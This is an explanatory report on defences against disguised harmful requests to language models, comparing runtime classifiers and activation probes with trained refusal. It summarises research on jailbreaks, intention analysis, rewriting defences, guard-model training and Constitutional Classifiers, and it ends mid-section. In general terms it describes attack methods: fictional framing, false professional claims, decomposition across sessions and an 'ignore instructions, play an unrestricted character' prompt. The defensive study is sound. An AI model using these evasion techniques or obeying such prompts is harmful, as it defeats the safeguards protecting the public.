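# Runtime intent analysis compared with training a language model's own judgment of disguised requests

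## Disguised requests and the two places to judge them

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid some uses, including help with weapons, fraud and breaking into computers, and train their models to decline such requests. People who want this help therefore have a reason to hide its purpose. They might put the question inside a story, claim a profession that would make it legitimate, or split the job into small pieces that look ordinary. A disguised request is one whose wording hides a harmful purpose from whoever judges it. The judge is nearly always a program, since no staff could read all the traffic.

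A developer can put the judgment of disguised requests in the answering model, which writes the reply, or in a runtime layer. Training can teach the answering model to recognise harmful purposes and respond suitably, and this learned tendency is its trained judgment. A runtime layer is any component outside the model's trained behaviour that inspects, rewrites or blocks traffic during use. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, makes almost the same distinction in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The report separates "behavioral alignment", which shapes a model's responses through training, from "detection and intervention", which covers automated systems that examine inputs and outputs and then act on them.

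### The path of a request

A question typed into a chat window usually goes through an input check first. The check is often a guard model, a separate language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or harmful. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, says such a model only decides whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, the most common arrangement is to block a harmful request and return a fixed refusal.

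There are alternatives to blocking at this stage. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a classifier that detects likely attempts to produce spam or malware. When it detects one, instructions are added to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, so the model still replies but under tighter guidance. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*'s comparison, blocking at the input made responses safer but left many more requests without a real answer. Passing the request on with a warning, or rewriting harmful parts of the reply afterwards, gave better results overall.

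If the request gets through, the answering model can answer it, decline it, or give what help it safely can and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI calls this last option a safe completion. An output check examines the reply, in many systems while the model is still writing it.

Later review looks beyond a single exchange. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account, which can expose an influence operation whose separate messages look innocent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff also assess flagged accounts in context, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. Penalties range from warnings to bans.

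OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with several runtime checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier scans every conversation for two topics, cybersecurity and biology or chemistry. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, another check monitors the numbers Astra computes as it writes. When their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check determines whether to resume. Accounts that trigger these monitors too often go to deeper review.

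That last kind of check, an activation probe, has features of both the runtime layer and trained judgment. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. A developer can add, adjust or switch off a probe without changing what the model writes, so by the definition above it belongs to the runtime layer. Yet a probe can only pick up what the answering model has learned to represent, and OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal security standard for AI models, argues that this dependence on the model often makes probes harder to bypass than filters that examine only text. The same dependence means that a probe cannot detect a disguise that leaves no trace in the model's activations.

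### Four requests

The difficulty is easier to see in particular cases, and four of them cover most of the ground.

A user asks how to kill a process (a running program) that will not close. Killing a process is routine and the user is disguising nothing, but a crude filter would react to the word "kill." A safeguard strict enough to catch clever disguises will probably also block some harmless requests like this one.

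Another user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice to make a poison. Poisoners are common in crime fiction, and nearly everyone who asks for such a scene wants it for a story. But if the chemist's dialogue contains a working method, someone could use it to make the poison. An input check has little evidence to judge by, because the risk depends largely on how much detail the reply contains. An output check and a well-trained answering model both have better evidence, and the model can also write the scene while keeping the chemistry vague.

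In the third case, someone says they test company networks for a living and asks how to exploit a particular flaw. Real testers ask this, but a thief could send the same message. Neither a guard model nor the answering model can distinguish the two from the text alone, so OpenAI partly addresses the problem by vetting users before giving them fuller access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) under ordinary access and 92% under the access meant for vetted defenders. Nearly all of that gap is work that a legitimate tester might want and that the ordinary safeguards block.

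The last example involves an agent, a model that acts through software tools instead of only replying. Over several hours, a user has it list a company's databases, write a backup script, compress some files and schedule a transfer to an outside server. Administrators routinely do each of these things, but if this user has no right to the data, the whole sequence is theft. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and researchers call this way of splitting a harmful task a decomposition attack. A check that examines one message at a time will pass every step. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends that filters consider the conversation so far, which helps when all the steps are in one conversation but not when the user spreads them across several conversations or accounts.

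### Counting the errors

Researchers measure safeguards by two error rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that succeed, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or declines. Many classifiers produce a score, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and the system acts when the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more innocent users.

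Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the trade-off between stopping harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They placed a scoring model called Jev in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested 970 benchmark prompts, 720 of them harmful and 250 harmless but alarmingly worded. On its own, the small model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts. When Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.50 or more, that fell to 2.4%, but refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A second setup blocked outright only at 0.90 and checked the replies to prompts scoring between 0.30 and 0.90. It let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. Which setup is better depends on how serious a developer considers each kind of error.

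No threshold can correct for scores that rank a harmless question above a harmful one. Jev gave 0.88 to a question about choking an opponent in judo and 0.47 to a question about sniping a local politician, so any threshold low enough to stop the question about the politician also stops the one about judo.

The attack success rate also depends on what researchers count as a success and on the mix of prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted every reply that was not a refusal, but when one of them read 40 randomly chosen answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts, only 34 contained anything harmful. At the 0.50 threshold, 0.4% of the harmful prompts from one benchmark got an answer, compared with 7.5% from another whose prompts were harder for Jev to classify. Because the model behind the filter is so small, these figures help illustrate the effect of thresholds but don't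 estimate how a leading system performs.

A bigger difference between such tests and real use is how common harmful requests are. About three quarters of the prompts in that experiment were harmful, but misuse is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a system receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its safeguard catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses only 0.1% of the rest.

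| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

So only 8% of the roughly 1,090 requests the safeguard blocks are harmful. It turns away about eleven innocent users for every harmful request it stops, because 0.1% of a huge group is far more people than 90% of a tiny one. The false-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for the two numbers to be equal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of live traffic. At that rate, the safeguard in the example would still block 500 innocent users, more than five for each harmful request it stops.

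The result depends heavily on the assumption that 100 requests are harmful. If misuse were ten times as common, the same safeguard would stop 900 harmful requests while still blocking about 1,000 harmless ones, which most developers would probably accept. The two errors also aren't equally serious, and the difference depends on the type of misuse. Ten successful requests for help with a biological weapon could matter more than any number of annoyed users, but ten successful requests for spam would not.

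A system can send the 1,090 people's requests to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them all. That check would be too expensive to run on the full million, which is why there are two tiers around Astra. Even so, OpenAI warned users before the release, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

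If attackers can retry, a 90% catch rate stops fewer than 90% of them. Someone who makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Whether one success is enough depends on the goal. OpenAI expects that a person trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so a single lapse would give them little. Each failed attempt also adds to the record against their account.

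The same arithmetic applies to trained judgment. An answering model that declines 0.1% of harmless requests also turns away a thousand people, though it has more opportunity to soften the error with a partial answer. Excessive caution is easier to correct in a classifier, because an engineer can adjust its threshold without changing the answering model. Correcting it in the answering model usually takes more training, which can disturb other behaviour.

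### Where to spend the effort

Large developers rarely judge disguised requests in only one of the two places. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically layer several protections, and an outside review by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that OpenAI protects GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time classifiers and account enforcement. A company that already uses both approaches needs to decide where the next month of work or block of computing power would do the most good.

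OpenAI has described one such decision. For GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, it concentrated on the runtime layer and added activation probes. For Astra, OpenAI writes, it "invested further into the model layer". In a set of tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain, but knowing whether training was the better use of effort would require comparing it with what the same effort would have achieved in the classifiers.

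The two kinds of safeguard can also work together. When OpenAI's monitoring marks an account as higher risk, Astra switches to a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI trained into it. Because the runtime layer flags risky accounts and the model's trained judgment determines how it responds to them, improving either one can make the other more useful.

If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's runtime layer. Trained judgment is part of the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it.

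## Stating or rewriting the purpose of a request before answering

Several defences against disguised requests try to work out what a request is for and state it in plain words. One instructs the answering model to write down the user's intention before it replies. Others reword the request, or train a guard model to describe the intention before it gives a verdict. The researchers who build these systems all use the word "intent", but it covers at least three things, and reading a request more carefully helps with only one.

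### What "intent" can mean

The stated purpose is the reason the user gives, such as writing a novel or testing networks for a living. The inferred purpose is the information or product that a careful reader of the whole request would conclude the user wants. The actual use is what the user later does with the answer, which they may not have decided yet. A program that sees only text can get better at inferring purposes, but it can't verify a stated purpose or foresee an actual use.

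If a request for a poisoning scene says it is for a novel and dwells on the tension between the characters, a reader would infer that the user wants a scene. Insistence on exact quantities and substitutes for hard-to-buy ingredients would suggest that the user wants the method, because no reader of crime fiction needs those details. That inference could be wrong, since some novelists are obsessive about accuracy, but they would still get a scene with less specific chemistry.

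Even a perfect inference of intent doesn't help in the network tester case, because the honest tester and the thief both want the same thing, a working way to exploit the flaw. Inferring intent can uncover a request that the wording hides, but it can't distinguish between two people who openly ask for the same thing.

### Naming the purpose, then answering

The most direct way to infer a request's purpose is to ask the answering model for it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, did this in two stages by adding instructions around the user's message, without changing the model itself. In the first stage, the model is told to identify the request's essential intention, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, to begin its reply with a set phrase, and not to answer the request yet. In the second stage, the model is given that whole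 exchange and told to answer the original request with the intention in mind while following its own safety rules. It can then use a plain description of the request as well as the disguised version when it writes the answer.

Zhang and colleagues think jailbreaks work because an elaborate scenario draws the model's attention away from the harmful question inside it. In the model Vicuna-13B, they measured attention, which roughly indicates how much each part of a prompt influences the words a model writes. Both stages reduced attention to the jailbreak text.

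Tests of the method covered eight models, from the small ChatGLM-6B to DeepSeek-67B and GPT-3.5, all far less capable than the systems people use in 2026. Three sets of attacks relied on elaborate framing, such as role-play and nested fiction. Two others used a program to search for text that makes a model comply. For the five models that were easiest to attack, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.8%. For Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5, which already refused most of the attacks, it fell from 13.8% to 0.1%. The weakest result was for MPT-30B, which still answered 19.2% of one set of disguised prompts, down from 89.6%.

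The scoring may make these figures look better than they should. On all but one set, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, which includes single words such as "illegal" and "unethical". A model that has just written about the legality of a request could easily use one of those words and still help, and the attack would be counted as a failure.

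The second stage increased Vicuna-7B's average reply time from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. Merging both stages into a single prompt removed the delay and worked almost as well for the two Vicuna models, but ChatGLM-6B answered 39.0% of one set of disguised prompts with the merged prompt, compared with 6.1% with the two-stage version.

Quality also fell somewhat. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, where a stronger model compares answers to everyday questions with those of an older system, Llama3-8B's win rate dropped from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%. Zhang and colleagues write that the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness, which is hard to accept for those two models. Because these tests use general questions, they don't measure how many alarming but harmless requests the method would refuse.

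Knowing what the user wants seems to explain only part of why models behave better with this method. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the intentions from the first stage with a blank marker or random words. Attacks then succeeded more often, but even when every intention was wrong, the success rate stayed below 10% on a large set of handwritten jailbreaks, much lower than with no defence. The researchers credit the format of the exchange for this remaining protection. The instruction to keep to the safety rules probably contributes too, since it is still there when the intention is replaced.

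A comparison with a simpler defence supports that reading, at least for some models. A standing safety reminder, without any intention analysis, cut DeepSeek-67B's average attack success rate from 60.0% to 5.4%, close to the 3.7% achieved with intention analysis. On Vicuna-7B, though, the reminder cut the rate only from 79.0% to 48.0%, compared with 2.9% for intention analysis. Prompting a model to consider a request before answering evidently gives some protection that a reminder doesn't, even if the model's description of the request is not always what matters.

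Zhang and colleagues also report that several models recognised the intention behind nearly 100% of disguised prompts. They counted an intention as recognised whenever the first-stage reply began with the set phrase, so the percentage measures whether the model followed a format. They add that replies which began that way did go on to describe the intention.

A model that recognizes a harmful purpose may still not refuse the request. Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B both passed the recognition test almost every time, yet Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 0.3% of the prompts and MPT-30B to 19.3%. The two-stage prompt is part of the runtime layer, but whether the model refuses after naming a harmful purpose depends on its trained judgment.

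### Letting the reply reveal the purpose

A weakness of intention analysis is that the model has to read the attacker's text to describe it, so the text can interfere with the description. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, tested the method on two newer models and found that long role-play prompts often got through. On Qwen-2.5-14B, two-stage analysis let through 12% and 13% of the attacks from two programs that generate such prompts, while the single-prompt version let through 22% and 24%.

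In one example, the attacker's text told the model to ignore its instructions and play an unrestricted character. The model began its first-stage reply by accurately stating the purpose of the request, then produced the harmful text in the same reply. It refused only in the second stage. A developer could keep that text from users by never showing them the first stage. The single-prompt version doesn't allow this, because the analysis and the answer arrive together.

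Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, SENTINEL, which looks for a request's purpose by comparing the request with the reply, without asking the model to describe anything. A reply that gives attackers what they want has to be about what they want, however elaborately they frame the request. The parts of the request that match the reply in meaning should therefore contain the real purpose, and the rest is probably framing.

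To find the matching parts, the program cuts the request and the partly written reply into short overlapping stretches of 5, 10 and 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each stretch it averages the model's activations, which gives a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. It then gives a weight pᵢ to each stretch rᵢ of the request and a weight qⱼ to each stretch aⱼ of the reply. Each set of weights adds up to 1, and the program adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

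Σ pᵢqⱼ d(rᵢ, aⱼ) − α [ Σ pᵢpₖ d(rᵢ, rₖ) + Σ qⱼqₗ d(aⱼ, aₗ) ]

Here d is the squared distance between two stretches. The first sum is small when the weight is on parts of the request and the reply that mean similar things. On its own, it would put all the weight on the closest pair, which would usually be too short to reveal a purpose. The bracketed part prevents this by rewarding weight on stretches that differ from one another, and α, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.25, controls the strength of that reward. If the model has drafted a poisoning scene full of chemistry, the weight should move to the words about the poison, whereas more of it should stay on the characters if the draft is mostly dialogue.

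The program then deletes low-weight words, using several cut-offs, and keeps two versions of what remains. It scores each version with a kind of activation probe that measures how far the model's activations lie along a direction separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the average score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply and adds a refusal. In the experiments, it checked every ten tokens, up to ten times. With those settings, it would miss harmful content that first appeared after about the first hundred tokens of a reply.

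Across four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, most attacks succeeded around 5% of the time or less against SENTINEL. Mistral-7B was the hardest model to protect. With no defence, it answered about 90% of three kinds of attack, and with SENTINEL it answered between 0.7% and 4% of them. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the two kinds of role-play attack that had often got past intention analysis succeeded less than 1% of the time against SENTINEL. Intention analysis was slightly better against some simpler attacks, letting through 2.0% of one kind compared with 3.3% for SENTINEL.

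Chen and colleagues describe SENTINEL's false-refusal rate as low, which is true for ordinary questions (1.6% to 3.1%) but not for harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones (21% to 34%). Without SENTINEL, Mistral-7B refused only 1.7% of these harmless lookalikes. Some rival defences did much worse, including one that refused 68% of them on the same model, but a developer using SENTINEL would still turn away roughly a quarter of the people who ask such questions.

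Unlike two-stage prompting, this method depends on finding the right part of the request. When Chen and colleagues assigned the weights at random, the system often mistook jailbreaks for harmless prompts. They also built an attack with full access to one of the models, Vicuna-7B, that tried to shift the weight onto irrelevant words. This moved the weight when they required only an agreeable opening, but the replies then tended to drift off topic or turn into gibberish. When they forced the reply to stay on topic, the purpose became visible again. No more than 6.7% of the attacks succeeded in either case. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a test of one small model by the defence's own designers.

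### Rewording the request

An older and cruder idea is to reword a request before the answering model sees it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* against attacks that add a string of near-gibberish to a harmful question. A program finds these strings by trying huge numbers of combinations, and they work only if the exact tokens survive. The researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, hoping it would keep the meaning of normal instructions but fail to reproduce the string. On Guanaco-7B, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 33%.

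Paraphrasing a request removes odd tokens, but a faithful paraphrase keeps any fictional frame. Paraphrasing can also damage harmless requests by dropping details. Jain and colleagues limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which would cut a long request short. They found that answers sometimes got worse and suggested paraphrasing only prompts that a detector had already marked as suspicious.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) infers what a request is asking for from the model's reply. The answering model first drafts a reply to the original request. If the draft is a refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise, a second model reads the draft without seeing the request and guesses what question it answers, choosing the most harmful candidate if there are several. The answering model then receives this plainly worded question. If it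 refuses, the system refuses the original request too, and if it answers, the user gets the first draft unchanged.

A request to plan a theft in the character of a master criminal illustrates the difference between paraphrasing and back-translation. The paraphrase kept the character, and the answering model complied. Back-translation reduced the prompt to a bare request to steal from a valuable target, which the model refused.

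Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests. The table gives some of their results as attack success rates. "Defence-aware" means that the attacking program, which revises its prompt until it works, could test its revisions on the defended system.

| Attack | Answering model | No defence | Paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated revision | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 12% |
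| Repeated revision, defence-aware | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 24% |
| Repeated revision | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 6% |
| Repeated revision, defence-aware | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 96% | 44% |
| Persuasive wording | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 62% | 30% |

Paraphrasing gave Vicuna-13B no protection against an attacker who could practise, and back-translation stopped only slightly more than half the attempts. Attacks that worked by repeated revision counted as successful only if a judging model scored the reply 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so a reply that scored 9 counted as a successful defence.

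Back-translation made the models moderately worse for ordinary users. It lowered GPT-3.5's average answer quality from 8.71 to 8.60 on a ten-point scale and Vicuna-13B's from 6.80 to 6.34. It also roughly doubled Vicuna-13B's response time, but most of the delay disappeared when the system read only the first 20 tokens of the second reply, which was enough to tell whether it was a refusal.

Back-translation works only if the answering model would refuse the plain version of a harmful request, so it can't make up for missing refusal training. Wang and colleagues also expect trouble with requests in cipher, because the second model may be unable to read the draft.

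A more basic problem is that the second model never sees the original request, so it can't consider anything the user said about themselves. Without the network tester's explanation and the thief's lie, both users appear only as someone asking how to exploit a flaw. That is reasonable if the developer would treat them alike anyway, but not if the explanation should affect the answer.

A more recent design tries to measure how much a request's framing affects its apparent risk. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, point out that a research purpose or a fictional setting can be a real part of a request or a disguise for a harmful one, and that the wording does not clearly separate the two. Their system writes five versions of each request that keep the objective and drop unnecessary context. Four language models then score the original and every rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. The system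 blocks the request if any text's average score reaches 6 and passes it unchanged if all the averages are below 3.

In between, the system compares the average score of the rewrites with that of the original. If the rewrites score higher, which suggests that the context was hiding a risk, the system sends the answering model the riskiest rewrite with a warning. It does this because the model is more likely to refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly. If the rewrites score no higher, the system sends the original with a warning.

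Against three kinds of jailbreak, SRD-GUARD stopped an average of 91.4% of attacks on an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B and all attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a set of harmless but sensitive requests, the false-refusal rates were 8% and 12%, only about two percentage points higher than without the defence. Those are good results for requests designed to be difficult. However, the method has to compute 24 risk scores for every request, as well as write the rewrites. Because one risky rewrite is enough to block a request, an honest request can be refused if a single rewrite drops the context that made it acceptable.

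Rewriting can also take the harmful part out of a request so that the model can answer it, whereas SRD-GUARD makes the suspected purpose more visible so that the model will refuse. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a guard model that sorts requests into four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. It refuses the worst and rewrites borderline ones into a safe form. The user with the poisoning scene might then get the scene without the chemistry, much as they would from a well-trained answering model. But a user with a good reason for wanting the missing part may get an answer to a question they didn't ask.

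### Training a guard model on written intentions

All of these methods depend on a model's existing ability to work out the purpose of a request. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people could teach that ability by example. They built AIMS, a dataset in which human annotators read difficult prompts and wrote down what the user wanted, and used it to train guard models. Their results therefore concern the runtime layer, not the answering model.

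The prompts came from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on part of it and kept prompts from the rest that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. About 70% of these were labeled adversarial, which fits the idea that disguised requests are the hardest to classify.

Six university students then wrote one sentence about each prompt's intent and rated its harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The students were told to infer only motives that the prompt's text supported, and to describe the user's goal instead of the trick. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

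The students often disagreed about which prompts were harmful. On prompts that more than one student rated, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This moderate agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had picked difficult prompts. The students' verdicts also differed from the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts. A guard trained on either set of labels therefore learns some judgments that other sensible people would dispute.

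Ferrao and colleagues compared descriptions of a prompt's intent using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, with 1 meaning identical. Two students' descriptions of the same prompt scored 0.62 on average, while descriptions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 against the students'. This suggests that a small model asked to name the purpose of a hard prompt often gets it wrong, which is a problem for methods that rely on one to do so. But the score reflects wording as well as meaning, and even the students' descriptions scored far below 1 against each other.

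The researchers used the annotations in four training regimes.

Supervised training teaches the guard to imitate annotators by writing the user's intent and then the label. Preference training starts from that guard and shows it pairs of answers, one written by a human and one containing a faulty description of the intent that the guard wrote itself. In one version of preference training, the faulty description leads to the wrong label. In the other, the label is right but the description misstates what the user wanted.

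In distillation, a larger model writes reasoning that leads to the correct label, sometimes guided by the human intent, and a smaller guard model learns to reproduce that reasoning.

The fourth regime is reinforcement learning, in which the guard produces many attempts of its own and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward here is a product:

reward = format × label × length × intent

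A wrong label makes the whole reward zero. For the last factor, a judging model, Gemma-3-27B, compares the guard's description of the intent with the human one and gives 1.0 for a good match, 0.5 for a decent match and 0.1 for a bad one. A correct label with a badly matched description therefore gets a tenth of the reward it would get with a good match. The judge's decisions on whether to reject an intent agreed with an expert's 74% of the time, compared with 80% agreement between the expert and a second person.

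Ferrao and colleagues tested the guards on five outside benchmarks and reported F1, which is high only when a guard catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful.

| Guard | Average F1 | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.792 | 4.7 ms |
| Preference, wrong-label version (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.812 | 5.5 ms |
| Distillation with human intents (Gemma-3-12B) | 0.822 | 33.0 ms |
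| Reinforcement with intent reward (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.836 | 25.3 ms |
| WildGuard 7B, an existing guard | 0.804 | 6.5 ms |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, an existing guard | 0.809 | 8.2 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B, an existing guard | 0.804 | 31.6 ms |

The best guard also beat GPT-5.4, a much more general model, which scored 0.815 without special training. Existing guards did better on three of the five benchmarks, including the one from the same family as the AIMS prompts. The best guard did well on a benchmark of harmless prompts with alarming words and one of real chatbot conversations. It is also more than five times slower than the supervised guard, because it writes out its reasoning first. The times come from processing all the benchmark prompts in one large batch, so they are useful for comparing guards but don't show how long one user would wait.

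For the preference result, Ferrao and colleagues ran each version ten times with different sets of bad intents, and the table shows the run that did best on separate validation data. The ten runs averaged only 0.795, barely above the supervised guard's 0.792. The version that penalised misdescribed intents paired with correct labels averaged 0.786, slightly below the guard.

When the supervised guard wrongly labelled a disguised request as safe, its description of the intent usually repeated the cover story, with words such as "hypothetical" or "educational", and left out the harmful content. In one prompt, the user asked the model to play a chemistry professor and describe an invented, supposedly harmless substance resembling a well-known poison. The supervised guard wrote that the user wanted a description of a hypothetical substance, and labelled the request safe. A guard with preference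 training mentioned the resemblance to the poison and flagged the request.

On the chatbot conversations, the supervised guard more often flagged something harmless, sometimes even when it had described the intent well. One user asked whether the model was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, which is a question about the rules. The supervised guard and the reinforcement-trained one described the intent in almost identical words, but only the supervised guard labeled it harmful. Like MPT-30B in the earlier experiment, it identified the purpose but did not act on it.

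Depending on the dataset, 27% to 34% of the supervised guard's errors remained after both kinds of preference training and the reinforcement learning. One of them raised the same problem as the network tester's case. A self-described civil engineer asked for detailed steps for destroying a huge old structure. An annotator judged the request harmful, but every guard wrote that the user wanted a demolition guide and passed the request. Ferrao and colleagues concede that this description is "not obviously incorrect".

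### Better intents or better labels

The AIMS annotators wrote an intent for each prompt and also replaced its existing label with a new one, so either change could explain any improvement in the guards.

Ferrao and colleagues separated the effect of better labels from that of intents in a distillation experiment that kept the models, prompts and training method the same. The guard's average F1 was 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 when the students' written intents were added. Each gain of 0.011 is about the size of the standard deviation among the ten preference runs with misdescribed intents (0.013), so a repeat of the experiment could easily split the improvement differently between labels and intents.

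Intent made a larger difference in other comparisons, which held the labels fixed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.668 on two validation sets when trained on the new labels alone, and 0.750 when trained to write the intent first. That is a large difference, although the researchers had also used those sets to choose the training settings. In reinforcement learning, adding rewards for a faithful intent of suitable length raised the average from 0.818 to 0.836. Both guards wrote an intent, so the gain came from rewarding better descriptions, though some of it may reflect what the much larger judging model contributed.

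These numbers suggest that explicit intent helps beyond the labels, and that it helps most when a guard would otherwise give a verdict without reasoning first. Before any training, asking Llama-3.1-8B for an intent as well as a label raised its score from 0.631 to 0.670. When the model was already reasoning step by step, the same request lowered its score slightly, from 0.687 to 0.669. Writing a sentence about the user's goal may help partly because it is a brief form of reasoning, which would fit the finding that two-stage prompting still worked with scrambled intentions. But this can't be the full explanation, because rewarding faithful intents made a difference even to a guard that already reasoned.

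A developer may not need to settle the question, because the same annotation work produced both the labels and the intents. The annotators typically spent about a minute on each prompt, or roughly 30 hours for the whole dataset.

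## External classifiers and activation probes

AIMS relied on human annotators, so a developer has to repeat the annotation for each new subject. Anthropic instead writes rules for a subject and has language models produce the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how this works for questions about weapons.

### From written rules to a classifier

The rules, called a constitution, list harmful and harmless subjects in plain English. For chemical weapons, the harmful subjects include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the harmless ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products.

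A model with no refusal training writes requests on all these subjects and then answers them. Another model filters out any refusals. A program makes many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or wrapping it in a known jailbreak. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Every version keeps the label of the rule it came from, so the classifier trains on many versions of the same forbidden question and learns what they have in common.

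Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train two language models as classifiers. One labels the request, and the other uses only the reply to estimate, after each token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. In a test with about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, some harmful information came out before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

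The harmless list for chemical weapons includes phishing, counterfeiting money and breaking into hospital computers. Anthropic forbids all of these, but a classifier that learns to ignore them can specialise in chemical weapons. This classifier would therefore let through the thief who poses as a network tester by design, and the answering model or a different classifier would have to stop him.

### Two systems behind the first results

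Like OpenAI, Anthropic argues in its February 2026 risk report that a non-expert would need repeated help to make a biological weapon, probably dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic is therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get past a safeguard on most harmful questions in a domain.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks in a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a success. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for Anthropic to release it.

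The better-known figures come from a later version with smaller classifiers, a longer harmless list and new thresholds. That version added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs, based on Anthropic's prices per token. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of only 19 conversations. Computer-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's refusal training alone and, according to Anthropic, 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

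These results describe two different systems. The earlier one withstood thousands of hours of attack in the contest. The later one rarely refused anyone, but the contest's participants never attacked it, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the contest's broader rules, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a participant in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

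The experiment is also a rare direct comparison of classifiers with trained judgment. On a sample of prompts from the contest, the model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16%, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The gap is large, but the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model whose refusal training was much weaker than what OpenAI reports for Astra. The starting rate was low because many attackers had changed their questions so much that even an unprotected model revealed little harmful information.

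### Reading the reply together with the request

A year later, Anthropic replaced most of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack, found in further testing, that exploited the separation between the two classifiers.

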